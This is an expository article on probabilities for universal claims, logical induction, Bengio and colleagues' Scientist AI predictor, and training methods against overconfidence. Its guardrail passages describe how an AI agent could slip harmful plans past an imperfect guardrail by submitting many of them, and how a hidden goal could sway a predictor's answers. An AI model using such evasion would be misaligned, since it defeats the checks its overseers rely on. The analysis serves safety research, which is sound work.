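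Williamson objects that this permits too much. A person who gives every coloring of the ravens equal probability is also coherent, and so is one who expects the next raven to be white because the last million were black. Believing only what all coherent priors agree on doesn't solve the problem, because even after a million black ravens, the probability that the next one is black could be anything from 0 to 1.

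In her thesis, *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, Chloé de Canson (2020) treats the strongest form of that conclusion as a serious possibility. She asks whether anyone is justified in being very confident that bread will go on nourishing people, or that planes will go on flying safely. Most Bayesians judge beliefs by their consequences, such as whether they lead to losing bets. De Canson proposes judging them by the means a person has for finding things out. Observation gives access only to what one has observed, so on this account no coherent degree of belief about the unobserved is more justified than any other. She argues that conditionalization doesn't help, because it only passes the justification of earlier beliefs on to later ones, and those earlier beliefs were about the unobserved too.

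De Canson also doubts that physics can supply the missing constraint. When a croupier spins a roulette wheel fast enough, almost any smooth distribution of starting speeds leads to nearly equal chances of red and black. Many philosophers conclude that the wheel's motion makes those chances objective, but de Canson argues that the motion alone doesn't, because the result still depends on an assumption about the starting speeds. A sufficiently jagged distribution could favor red.

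Her skepticism is hard to refute on its own terms, but it gives no reason to prefer 99% to 1% as the probability that the next raven is black after a million black ones. For anyone who cares about accurate forecasts, the loss table provides a reason, though not one that would satisfy a skeptic. The uniform prior loses very little when there is no pattern and gains a great deal when there is one. That supports using a prior that can learn, and the uniform prior is only one of many that can.

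In another chapter, de Canson argues that nobody should give a claim about the unobserved a probability of exactly 0 or 1, a requirement she calls humility. Humility is weaker than regularity because it doesn't cover every possible claim. It rules out the probability of 0 that maximum entropy and the uniform prior both give to "all ravens are black" in an infinite population, but it allows the probability of one in 10³⁰ that maximum entropy gives the same claim about 100 ravens.

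## Mathematical results: probabilities over sentences and the Scientist AI proposal

A general AI system has to assign probabilities to sentences of every kind, including "this drug is safe for children" and "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", which a prior over the proportion of black ravens doesn't cover. These probabilities should respect the logical connections between sentences. Universal sentences are again the hard case, because the usual laws of probability connect them only loosely with their instances.

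### The Gaifman and Cournot conditions

Hutter and colleagues study priors over all sentences of a formal language that can express ordinary mathematics. Under the usual laws of probability, "all ravens are black" can be at most as probable as "the first n ravens are black", and it can be much less probable however large n becomes.

For example, a prior could give the law a probability of 0.3 while the probability that the first n ravens are all black falls towards 0.5 as n grows. The difference of 0.2 is the probability that every raven with a name is black but some nameless raven is not. Reports that named ravens are black don't count against that possibility, so as they accumulate, confidence in the law rises towards a limit of 0.3/0.5 = 60%.

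The Gaifman condition, which the logician Haim Gaifman introduced in 1964, rules this out. It says that the probability of a universal sentence is the limit of the probabilities of its finite conjunctions:

P(all ravens are black) = limit, as n grows, of P(ravens 1 to n are all black)

The list of ravens has to include every one that the language can name.

The uniform prior over proportions meets this condition, but only because both sides are 0. Learning therefore needs a second condition, named after the nineteenth-century French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot. His principle was that an event of probability 0, singled out in advance, does not happen. This implies that anything that can happen should have a probability above 0.

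The strong version of this condition, regularity for sentences, requires a positive probability for every sentence that is true in some possible world. Hutter and colleagues show that it conflicts with the Gaifman condition. For example, suppose a language's only name is "Huginn", which refers to a raven. "Something other than Huginn exists" could be true, so the strong version requires it to have a positive probability. But the Gaifman condition allows an existence claim only as much probability as its named examples provide. Huginn is the only named thing and can't be other than itself, so the probability must be 0.

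Hutter and colleagues therefore use a weaker Cournot condition, which requires a positive probability only for sentences that are true in some "separating" world. In such a world, if two properties that the language can describe are different, something that can be named in the language has one and lacks the other. So if any raven isn't black, at least one raven that can be named isn't black.

Their theorem is that a prior can confirm every universal hypothesis that is true in some separating world if, and only if, it meets both the Gaifman condition and this weaker Cournot condition. To confirm a hypothesis here means that its probability approaches 1 as its instances turn out true one after another. The main step is short. Because the law implies all its instances,

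P(law | first n instances) = P(law) / P(first n instances)

The Gaifman condition makes the denominator approach P(law), and the Cournot condition keeps P(law) above 0, so the ratio approaches 1. If either condition fails for a law, the ratio doesn't approach 1. The prior that reserves one half for "all ravens are black" meets both conditions for that law. A law with a prior of one in a trillion also meets the Cournot condition, and the theorem doesn't limit how long the ratio takes to get close to 1.

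Hutter and colleagues also prove that a prior with both properties exists if the language has a countable vocabulary. One way to build such a prior is to list the sentences that are true in some separating world, choose one such world for each, and give these worlds weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. Every sentence on the list is true in at least one of these worlds, so its probability is positive. The Gaifman condition holds in each world, so it also holds in the mixture.

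### Certainty about arithmetic

A reasoner that satisfies the Gaifman condition and makes no mistakes in arithmetic is correctly certain whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, even without a proof. The conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Calculation can settle any single instance, so the reasoner gives each true instance a probability of 1. If the conjecture is true, every finite list of instances has probability 1, and by the Gaifman condition so does the conjecture. If it is false, some even number is a counterexample, so the conjecture has probability 0.

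The same argument applies to the claim that a given computer program will run forever, which is true if the program is still running after every finite number of steps. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for all programs. So no program can calculate a prior that meets the Gaifman condition and is certain of ordinary arithmetic. Real systems can only approximate the prior that the theorem describes.

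### Completing partial knowledge

People usually know the probabilities of only a few sentences. Hutter and colleagues give three examples: a coin lands heads with probability 1/2, "all electrons have the same charge" has a probability extremely close to 1, and the axiom that there are infinitely many natural numbers has a probability of exactly 1. They prove which sets of probabilities like these can be extended to all sentences without contradiction. When many extensions are possible, they choose the one with the smallest entropy relative to a starting prior.

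With a single constraint, this method multiplies the probability of every world where the sentence is true by one factor, and the probability of every other world by another. Suppose the starting prior gives probability 0.5 to the law "all ravens are black" and spreads the rest uniformly over the possible proportions of black ravens. If evidence from genetics then raises the law's probability to 0.7, the factors are 1.4 and 0.6. Seeing ten black ravens after that raises the law's probability to about 96%. If the remaining 0.3 had instead been distributed by maximum entropy, the same ten ravens would have raised it to 99.96%. The difference arises because the starting prior gives substantial weight to the possibility that nearly all ravens are black.

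### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch and colleagues, 2016) gives up the Gaifman condition to get a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences. The program revises these probabilities every day while a theorem prover works through the consequences of a set of axioms.

The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.3. The traders are programs that choose their trades fairly quickly (in polynomial time). On any day, a trader's shares have a possible value for each assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that the proofs found so far allow. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below a fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is any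 way of setting prices that no such trader can exploit.

This requirement keeps the prices of undecided sentences away from $0 and $1. Suppose the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, and its price sinks towards $0. A trader could buy one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It would spend at most $1 but acquire more and more shares. Since no proof ever refutes the sentence, each share could still be worth $1, so the trader exploits the market. A logical inductor's price therefore can't sink to $0. Buying shares in the sentence's negation likewise keeps the price from approaching $1.

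Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if the axioms don't refute a sentence, its long-run probability is at least a fixed positive constant times 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the sentence's shortest description. This bound is lower for sentences that need longer descriptions, so it avoids the contradictions that a single minimum for all sentences would cause.

Prices of provable sentences approach $1, often long before the theorem prover reaches them. If a program can quickly generate a series of theorems, traders can profit by buying them whenever they are cheap, so later theorems in the series start out close to $1. For digits of π that are too far out to calculate in time, the price of "this digit is 7" settles near 10 cents if the digits show no pattern that a fast trader can use.

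The method is far too slow for practical use. The published algorithm sets each day's prices by simulating a growing number of traders and searching by brute force for prices at which their combined trades make almost no profit. Its guarantees also apply only in the long run. Prices on a given day may be badly wrong, and no program can calculate how long to wait for good ones. If one could, it could also sort the provable sentences of arithmetic from the refutable ones, which logicians have proved impossible.

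A logical inductor can also remain uncertain of a universal claim however many of its instances are proved. Suppose reports of black ravens are added to the list of proved sentences forever. Together they still don't imply that all ravens are black, because there might be a raven that no report mentions. The law remains undecided, so its price stays below $1 even in the limit. Someone who worries about unreported ravens may welcome this, but it is less attractive in arithmetic. For any particular length, one can check that no proof of that length from the axioms ends in a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms strong enough for arithmetic can't prove that this holds for every length. A logical inductor therefore becomes certain of each instance without becoming certain that the axioms are consistent.

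Will Sawin and Abram Demski had shown in 2013 that computable methods can't avoid this kind of drawback. If a computable method's probabilities approach 1 for every true claim of the form "all numbers pass this test", where a calculation can settle each case, the method must end up disbelieving some more complicated true claims, such as those of the form "for every number there is a second number such that the pair passes this test".

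### The Scientist AI and its prior

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes making AI safer with a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. The system depends on a predictor that assigns probabilities to sentences. It could help with research, or serve as a guardrail that estimates how much harm an AI agent's next action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The 2025 paper argues for this without equations, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) supplies the mathematics for the predictor.

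The predictor deals with statements that are either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030." "Hello!" doesn't qualify, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" does. Most of the training data would record who said what, where and when. If flat-earth websites claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the data would record only that they made the claim, no matter how many of them repeat it. The claim itself is a separate statement, and the predictor has to infer its probability.

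The prior covers causal models, which are programs that specify how the truth of each statement depends on other statements and on chance. It must give every causal model a positive probability. Bengio and colleagues intend it to favor models with short descriptions, as Solomonoff's prior does. They assume that at least one model is correct, on the grounds that people can write any known scientific theory as a program. Conditioning the prior on the training data gives the posterior, which the predictor should approximate.

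A positive prior on every model plays much the same role as the Cournot condition, but the definitions include no counterpart to the Gaifman condition. They treat "all ravens are black" and "raven 17 is black" as separate statements, and Bengio and colleagues note that their framework doesn't handle logical constraints directly. A causal model can connect the two, for example by treating the law as a common cause of every raven's color, and the data may favor such models. But if the connection is too weak, Hutter and colleagues' theorem implies that confidence in a true law can get stuck below 1, as in the example where it never exceeded 60%.

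### Outputs strictly between 0 and 1

The predictor is a neural network that takes a question and its context and returns a number strictly between 0 and 1. The posterior itself can be exactly 0 or 1, as with a direct observation, a program's output or a proven theorem. Bengio and colleagues describe the restriction on outputs as a training convention. The network works in log-odds, so excluding 0 and 1 keeps the training calculations finite. The output for a proven theorem can keep approaching 1 as training continues.

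Each output also has a fixed number of binary digits, but the 2026 paper doesn't specify how many. With 16 digits, the smallest positive output would be one in 65,536. That is too large for a million-ticket lottery with one winner, because if every ticket had at least that probability of winning, the probabilities would add up to more than 1. With 64 digits, the smallest positive output would be about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, which is small enough for any real lottery.

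If a theorem follows from the data, its posterior probability is 1 even if nobody has found the proof. The predictor may not have found the proof either, so an honest answer could be 0.6. The 2025 paper calls this computational uncertainty, because more computation would reduce it without new data. In the 2026 design, a second component called the Explainer suggests intermediate statements, such as steps of a possible proof. The predictor estimates their probabilities and uses them to improve its answer.

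Posterior probabilities of exactly 0 also leave some conditional probabilities undefined. When someone asks what would follow if 7 were even, every answer satisfies the training objective equally well. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a safety risk in the 2025 paper, because a hidden goal inside the network could influence such answers without increasing the training loss. They propose avoiding inconsistent questions, which works when the inconsistency is obvious, but no algorithm can detect every inconsistency.

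### Claims that nobody can observe

Nobody can directly observe whether the sender of an email meant to deceive. Bengio and colleagues class intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so the predictor can only infer their probabilities. But the prior and the data determine the posterior probability exactly. "The posterior probability that the sender meant to deceive is below 0.2" is therefore a mathematical claim that enough computation could settle.

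Users would need to leave a margin for error. Suppose the predictor's answers are very likely to be within 0.03 of the posterior. If the answer is 0.12, the posterior is very likely between 0.09 and 0.15. Someone who needs the posterior to be below 0.1 would need an answer below 0.07.

The margin covers only mistakes in approximating the posterior. People can check rain forecasts against the weather, but they have no record of true intentions for checking forecasts about motives. Two priors could assign the same probabilities to everything observable but different probabilities to claims about motives, and no amount of data would remove the difference. Bengio and colleagues define honesty as approximating the posterior without regard to the effects of the answer, so a predictor that matched either posterior would count as honest.

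The law that all ravens are black is in between. Forecasters can test predictions about the next thousand ravens, but the probability that the law holds in an unlimited population always depends partly on the prior.

### Epistemic caution

Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to be near-certain only when the posterior is too. They call this property epistemic caution and define it at different levels, each given by a number ρ between 0 and 1. The predictor fails on a question at level ρ if

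- it gives more than 1 − ρ/2 while the posterior is below 1 − ρ, or
- it gives less than ρ/2 while the posterior is above ρ.

A predictor is epistemically cautious if, at every level, the share of questions on which it fails approaches 0 as training continues. At level 0.1, for example, a predictor fails on a question if it assigns a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9, or a probability below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1.

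| Predictor | Posterior | Failure at level 0.1? | Failure at any level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.85 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.04 | 0.12 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.94 | 0.10 | No | Yes |
| 0.999999 | 0.91 | No | Yes |
| 0.96 | 0.93 | No | No |
| 0.50 | 0.999 | No | No |

The third row is a huge error, but it passes at level 0.1 because 0.94 is too low to count as confident at that level. It fails at level 0.2. In general, an answer above one half fails at some level if the posterior is more than twice as far from 1 as the answer is. If the predictor gives 99%, for example, the posterior must be at least 98%. Similarly, a low answer fails at some level if it is less than half the posterior.

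The last row shows that the definition penalizes only overconfidence. A program that answers 0.5 to every question is useless, but it never fails at any level and so counts as perfectly cautious. A high score for caution alone would therefore not show that a system had learned anything. For a predictor to count as accurate, Bengio and colleagues also require it to approach the posterior, which a constant 0.5 does not do.

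### What the proof assumes

The proof that the predictor becomes cautious takes only a few lines. A failure at level 0.1 means that the predictor differs from the posterior by more than 0.05. Bengio and colleagues assume that the predictor converges to the posterior as training continues, so the share of questions with a gap that large shrinks to 0, and so does the share of failures. The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the convergence assumption.

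The 2025 paper explains why convergence is hard by comparing the search for good theories to a search for mountains by someone who can't see and has only an altimeter. Regularities in the landscape help the searcher guess where the next mountain is, but the searcher can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, which still leaves out theories that nobody has thought of.

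Missing a theory can make a predictor overconfident. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well and have the same prior, but one gives an event a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.5. The posterior probability of the event is the average, 0.745. A predictor that has found only the first theory will answer 0.99, which is a failure at level 0.1. More computation may eventually uncover the second theory, but the theorem gives no bound on how long that will take.

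The guarantee also holds only on average over the questions that users ask. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor with finite training may still be overconfident on rare questions, much as a well-established scientific theory can fail when an experiment tests it under new conditions. A failure rate of one in 1,000 would allow 1,000 failures in a million questions, and they could all concern the same unfamiliar danger. An adversary could also search for these failures. If an AI agent submitted 10,000 different harmful plans to a guardrail that wrongly approved one in 1,000, about ten would get through. The 2026 paper leaves adversarial questions for later work.

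Even a perfectly converged predictor would only match the posterior, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge can be wrong. If poor data or an unfortunate prior leads to a posterior of 0.999 for a false claim, a predictor that answers 0.999 passes at every level. Their prior gives every model a positive probability, which rules out permanent certainty that a possible model is false, but a finite dataset may still not contain enough evidence to correct a very low starting probability. Epistemic caution measures only whether the network adds overconfidence of its own, so it can't detect overconfidence that comes from the prior or the data.

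### When the predictor estimates harm

Overconfidence is most dangerous in a guardrail. The 2025 paper describes a case in which two explanations fit the data equally well but only one implies that an action is harmful. Suppose one puts the chance that a new drug causes serious harm at zero and the other puts it at 20%. Averaging the two gives a posterior probability of harm of 10%. Ordinary training methods can produce a network that relies on just one explanation, because the data don't favor either. A guardrail with a limit of 1% approves the drug if the network relies on the explanation that predicts no harm. Relying on the other explanation leads it to reject the drug, which may be a loss but doesn't injure anyone.

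In the 2026 design, the guardrail blocks an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. Suppose the limit is 0.5 in natural logarithms, and the probability of harm is 0.001 without the answer and 0.002 with it. The log-odds rise by about 0.69, so the guardrail should block the answer. If the predictor underestimates the second probability as 0.0011, the estimated rise is only about 0.10 and the guardrail lets the answer through.

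That mistake isn't a failure of epistemic caution at any level, because 0.0011 is more than half of 0.002. The convergence assumption doesn't rule it out at any given stage of training either, because it concerns the difference between the two probabilities, here 0.0009. When the risk is low, a small difference can be a large relative error. A predictor that is within 0.001 of the posterior on every question could still assign a probability of one in a million to a disaster whose posterior probability is nearly one in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues recommend conservative limits to allow for approximation errors, but for rare disasters the margin has to reflect the error in log-odds.

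To avoid infinite log-odds, the design also raises any probability below a small minimum to that minimum before comparing probabilities. If the minimum is one in a million, the comparison shows no change when an answer raises the risk of a global catastrophe from one in a billion to one in a million. A lower minimum would reveal the increase, but the guardrail would then depend on estimates of extremely small probabilities, which are the hardest to check.

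The paper's main safety theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that repeatedly underestimates harm in ways that together make a disaster possible. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained networks with similar loss, multiplied by a limit on how much training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both factors should be small but acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly.

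To illustrate how rare dangerous predictors might be, they imagine a mental-health chatbot that could do serious harm only if the guardrail made 100 wrong judgments for each of 100 users. If each error occurred in one in 100 predictors, independently of the others, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000 errors. They stress that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Ord and colleagues' point about flawed arguments applies to the example's independence assumption. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the errors have a common cause, such as a single misunderstanding about mental illness, and a one in 100 chance that this cause produces them all, then the chance of all 10,000 errors is at least one in 100,000.

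### What exists so far

The July 2026 paper contains definitions, arguments and proofs but reports no trained Scientist AI predictor. It specifies what converting raw text into labeled records must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for doing so. It also leaves experimental tests of epistemic caution to future work. The 2025 paper cites methods that can approximately sample causal models from a posterior, but says that researchers had tried them only on theories of narrow domains, which were short enough to be handled by networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

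The 2026 design does not start from an existing language model, but Bengio and colleagues suggest that researchers could fine-tune one on labeled records with the new objective and see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. They also propose checking whether a predictor answers consistently across paraphrases and translations, and whether it distinguishes "someone claimed this" from "this is true". These checks can expose mistakes even when the posterior is unknown, but measuring epistemic caution requires the posterior, which nobody can calculate for a system that covers all of science.

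## Training experiments: what pushes models to extremes and what holds them back

### Words the model has never seen

The Scientist AI predictor exists only on paper, but for decades engineers have been training systems that output probabilities. One of their first problems was a probability of exactly 0. Early language models estimated the chance that "raven" follows "black" by dividing the number of times "black raven" appeared in the training text by the number of times "black" appeared. If the phrase never appeared, the estimate was 0, and the log loss was infinite on any new text that contained it.

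The simplest repair, add-one smoothing, pretends that every word in the vocabulary has followed "black" one extra time. If a word followed "black" c times out of N, and the vocabulary has V words, its probability becomes

(c + 1)/(N + V)

This is Laplace's rule with V outcomes instead of two. It removes the zeros but works badly when V is large. Suppose "black" appears 1,000 times, followed by 300 different words from a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Each unseen word gets a probability of 1 in 51,000, and the 49,700 unseen words together get 97%. A word that followed "black" 100 times drops from 10% to 0.2%.

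I. J. Good published a better method in 1953 and credited the main idea to Alan Turing. It estimates the total probability of unseen words from the words seen exactly once. If someone removes one of the 1,000 observations at random, the chance that the removed word then looks unseen is the share of observations that are one-offs. If 150 words followed "black" exactly once, unseen words get 15% in total, or about three in a million each. Good–Turing smoothing also lowers the other counts. A word seen r times counts as having been seen

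(r + 1) × Nᵣ₊₁ / Nᵣ

times, where Nᵣ is the number of words seen r times. In 1991 Kenneth Church and William Gale tested this on word pairs in 44 million words of news text. Pairs that appeared once in the first half appeared on average about 0.45 times in the second half, almost exactly as the formula predicted.

Good–Turing smoothing needs a varied sample. Its basic formula sets the probability of a new color equal to the share of observations whose color has appeared only once, so the probability is 1 after one black raven and 0 after two. The method suits vocabularies, where new words keep turning up, but isn't useful for judging a law that has had no exceptions.

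Neural networks don't need either repair to avoid zeros. Their last step, the softmax function, turns a list of raw outputs z₁, z₂, … into probabilities

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

and an exponential is never 0, except when the computer rounds it. But a softmax probability can be as close to 0 as the raw outputs make it, and ordinary training tends to push the outputs apart.

### Why the outputs keep growing

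The smallest possible network has one adjustable number w, which in this example is the log-odds that a raven is black. If all the ravens in the training data are black, the average log loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)). This loss keeps falling as w rises and never reaches a minimum. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves w a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If w starts at 0 and the step size is 1, the probability the network gives to other colors is about one in 1,000 after 1,000 steps and about one in a million after a million steps.

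The average loss is the same for ten black ravens as for ten thousand, so the network ends up equally confident in both cases. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of an exception shrinks with the number of observations, but the network's estimate of it shrinks with the number of training steps, even though repeating the same data provides no new evidence.

If one of the 100 ravens were white, the log-odds would stop growing at ln 99, a probability of 99%. They keep growing only if the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the weights gets every training example right. Doubling the last layer's weights then doubles every logit and lowers the loss on every example. In 2018 Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved for linear classifiers that gradient descent on separable data makes the weights grow without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. Large networks can memorize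 even randomly assigned labels, so nearly any dataset is separable for them.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found signs of this in 2017. Late in training, an image classifier's log loss on new images got worse while its error rate kept improving. Calibration was also worse in larger networks and in those trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

Networks can also give extreme probabilities on inputs unlike their training data. Most networks of the 2010s used rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with 0, so these networks are made of linear pieces. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually stays within a single piece, where the logits change at a constant rate. In 2019 Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, confidence in some class approaches 1 in almost every direction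 as an input moves further away.

Suppose a network separates ravens from crows by beak length, and the log-odds of "raven" rise by 2 for each centimeter above 6. A 7-centimeter beak gives "raven" a probability of 88%. A 20-centimeter beak gives log-odds of 28, so the network assigns "crow" a probability of less than one in a trillion, even though the training data included no bird like that and the bird is probably neither species. Hein and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by also training networks to have low confidence on noise images.

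Models also make ordinary mistakes with high confidence. In one example from *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a standard image network labels an "8" as a "6" with 99.95% confidence. An alternative network, which can also assign belief to sets of classes, labels it "8" with 49.7% confidence. We can't tell from one chosen example how often this happens, but under the log score the penalty for the first network's mistake is at least 7.6, which would cancel the benefit of a great many correct answers.

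### Rescaling the output

Temperature scaling is the simplest remedy. It divides every raw output by the same number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

After training, the engineer chooses the T that minimizes log loss on examples the network hasn't trained on. With two classes, T = 2 halves the log-odds, so odds of 10,000 to 1 become 100 to 1, and 99.99% becomes 99%. The 2017 paper made the method popular. For one image network with 100 classes, the method reduced the ECE from about 0.17 to about 0.01.

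This only rescales what the network has learned. The most probable class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, and the same temperature applies to every input. With T = 2, the 20-centimeter beak still gets log-odds of 14, or about a one-in-a-million chance of being a crow's. If a network is overconfident on strange inputs but correctly confident on familiar ones, a temperature that corrects the overconfidence will make it underconfident on the familiar inputs.

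Temperature scaling can backfire for universal claims. If the network is right about every held-out example, the log loss keeps falling as T approaches 0, and the "calibrated" confidence rises towards 1. Held-out data can correct excessive confidence only if they include examples the network gets wrong.

### Softer targets and entropy penalties

Label smoothing changes the training targets. Instead of probability 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the network has to match

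1 − ε + ε/K for the correct class, and ε/K for each other class

where K is the number of classes and ε is often 0.1. The loss now has a minimum at finite logits. With two classes and ε = 0.1, the best output is 95%, so the log-odds stop growing at about 2.9. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the method for image classification, in a paper published in 2016, and reported a gain in accuracy of about 0.2 percentage points. In 2019 Rafael Müller, Simon Kornblith and Geoffrey Hinton found that it also improved calibration.

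Add-one smoothing and label smoothing both, in effect, add imaginary observations. Add-one smoothing adds a fixed number, which matters less as real data accumulate, while label smoothing adds imaginary exceptions in proportion to the data. After a million black ravens, label smoothing has added 50,000 imaginary ravens of another color, so the target probability for black is still 95%. The network learns this fixed floor on the probability of other colors as though it were a fact about the world.

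An entropy penalty rewards the network for spreading out its probabilities. The loss becomes

−ln p(correct class) − β × H(p)

where H is the entropy of the output and β sets the strength of the penalty. Gabriel Pereyra and colleagues tested this in 2017 on image classification, language modeling, translation and speech recognition, and it improved results across these tasks. The penalty also keeps the logits finite. When there are two classes and one is always correct, the loss is lowest where p × ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1/β. That gives 99.995% for β = 0.1 and 78% for β = 1. Like label smoothing, the penalty changes the weights during training, so it can affect which answers the network gets right.

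Bassetti, Pospíšil and colleagues (2025), in *An Entropy-Optimal Path to Humble AI*, build the idea into the whole network. Every layer outputs a probability distribution, and every layer has its own entropy term in the loss. The training algorithm avoids gradient descent. It adjusts one group of variables at a time and solves each of these smaller problems exactly. One of the lemmas shows how entropy penalties and temperature are related. Suppose each option i has a cost bᵢ, and the task is to choose probabilities wᵢ that minimize

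Σ wᵢbᵢ + ε Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ

The solution is a softmax of −bᵢ/ε, so the entropy term's weight, ε, is a temperature. The solution has the same exponential form as the one for Jaynes's loaded die. If two options have b values of 0 and 1, the first gets 62% at ε = 2, 73% at ε = 1 and 99.995% at ε = 0.1. Without the entropy term, it would get exactly 100%.

Bassetti and colleagues report better predictions of the onset of El Niño and La Niña, two phases of a Pacific climate cycle, from only a few years of data. That improvement alone doesn't show that the near-certain predictions are right as often as their probabilities imply. The lemma also doesn't specify ε, which determines how close the probabilities come to 0 or 1.

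Some researchers lower entropy instead. *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025) describes experiments in which minimizing entropy alone improved a language model with 32 billion parameters enough to match or beat GPT-4o on a scientific programming benchmark. One version needed no labeled answers and no change to the model's parameters. Lowering entropy can therefore make a model more accurate, presumably because the model gives its most probable answer more often. But the procedure uses no information about which answers are correct, so the added confidence isn't based on new evidence.

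### Averaging over many networks

*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) attributes part of neural networks' overconfidence to their reliance on a single setting of the parameters. Many settings fit the same data and disagree elsewhere. Bayesian learning averages their predictions, weighting each setting by its posterior probability:

p(answer | data) = Σ p(answer | setting) × p(setting | data)

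A real network has too many settings to compute this sum exactly, so researchers approximate it. In 2017 Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained several copies of a network from different random starting points and averaged their outputs. When they trained the copies on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, the averaged output was much less confident than a single network's.

Averaging also limits the confidence of ReLU networks far from their data. In the beak example, suppose the slope is normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. For a very long beak, each possible network puts nearly all its probability on one answer, and for the 2.3% of networks with a negative slope, that answer is "crow". The average probability of the other answer therefore approaches 97.7% instead of 100%. Agustinus Kristiadi, Hein and Philipp Hennig showed in 2020 that treating only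 the last layer's weights as uncertain is enough to produce such a limit.

Averaging the networks makes the result less extreme only if their predictions differ. If every copy was trained only on black ravens for a million steps, their average is as extreme as any one of them. An exact Bayesian average is less extreme because it includes settings that fit the data slightly less well, such as a 99% proportion of black ravens. If the prior over that proportion is uniform, the average is Laplace's rule. The table below compares the methods on the one-number network.

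| Method | Probability that the next raven is black, after 100 black ravens | After a million |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss, unlimited training | approaches 100% | approaches 100% |
| Temperature scaling, all held-out ravens black | approaches 100% | approaches 100% |
| Average of several such networks | approaches 100% | approaches 100% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 95% | 95% |
| Entropy penalty, β = 0.1 | 99.995% | 99.995% |
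| Exact Bayesian average, uniform prior | 99.0% | 99.9999% |

Only the last row depends on the amount of evidence. Label smoothing and entropy penalties prevent certainty by setting a limit on confidence in advance, and a limit low enough for poorly tested claims is too low for well-tested ones. Real networks share what they learn across many kinds of examples, so they won't match these figures. The remedies' good results on image benchmarks come from data with many mistakes, so they don't show that the remedies would handle a law with no observed exceptions.

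### Five scoring rules as rewards

Another approach is to train a model directly on the quality of its probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The reward can be a proper scoring rule. In theory, all strictly proper rules favor the same honest forecast, so the choice among them shouldn't matter.

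Turtel and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI language model that anyone can download. They collected 8,041 yes-or-no questions about news events between July 2024 and January 2026, such as whether an election candidate would win. The model read a summary of news published before a cutoff date, reasoned about it and gave a probability. The questions resolved between one week and three months later. The researchers trained several versions of the model on 7,076 questions, changing only the reward between versions, and tested them on the other 965.

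The five scoring rules differ in where they penalize errors most. A proper score can be viewed as a set of small bets, one at every probability q between 0 and 1, with a weight that sets the stakes at each q. The Brier score has equal stakes everywhere. The log score has stakes proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), which are 25 times higher at 1% than at 50%. The Beta(8,8) score has its highest stakes around 50%, where they are more than six billion times higher than at 1%. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities. For a forecast probability p, the spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²).

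| Reward | ECE | Brier loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.110 | 0.186 | 0.559 |
| Log | 0.043 | 0.165 | 0.513 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.165 | 0.519 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.168 | 0.527 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.168 | 0.522 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.173 | 0.554 |

For comparison, 28.5% of the test events happened, and a forecaster who gave 28.5% every time would have a Brier loss of 0.204. All five versions improved on the untrained model. The Beta(8,8) version improved calibration least, as expected, since its reward barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.01%. It also wrote the longest answers, about seven times as long as the spherical version's, so the five versions didn't use the same amount of computation.

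The log and Brier versions reached nearly the same Brier loss but improved in different ways. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the improvement into three parts: less systematic bias, more use of relevant information, and less random variation. Both versions improved mainly through reduced bias. The Brier version gained more than the log version from using relevant information (3.7% of the untrained model's loss, compared with 1.3%) and less from reducing random variation (0.4%, compared with 2.6%).

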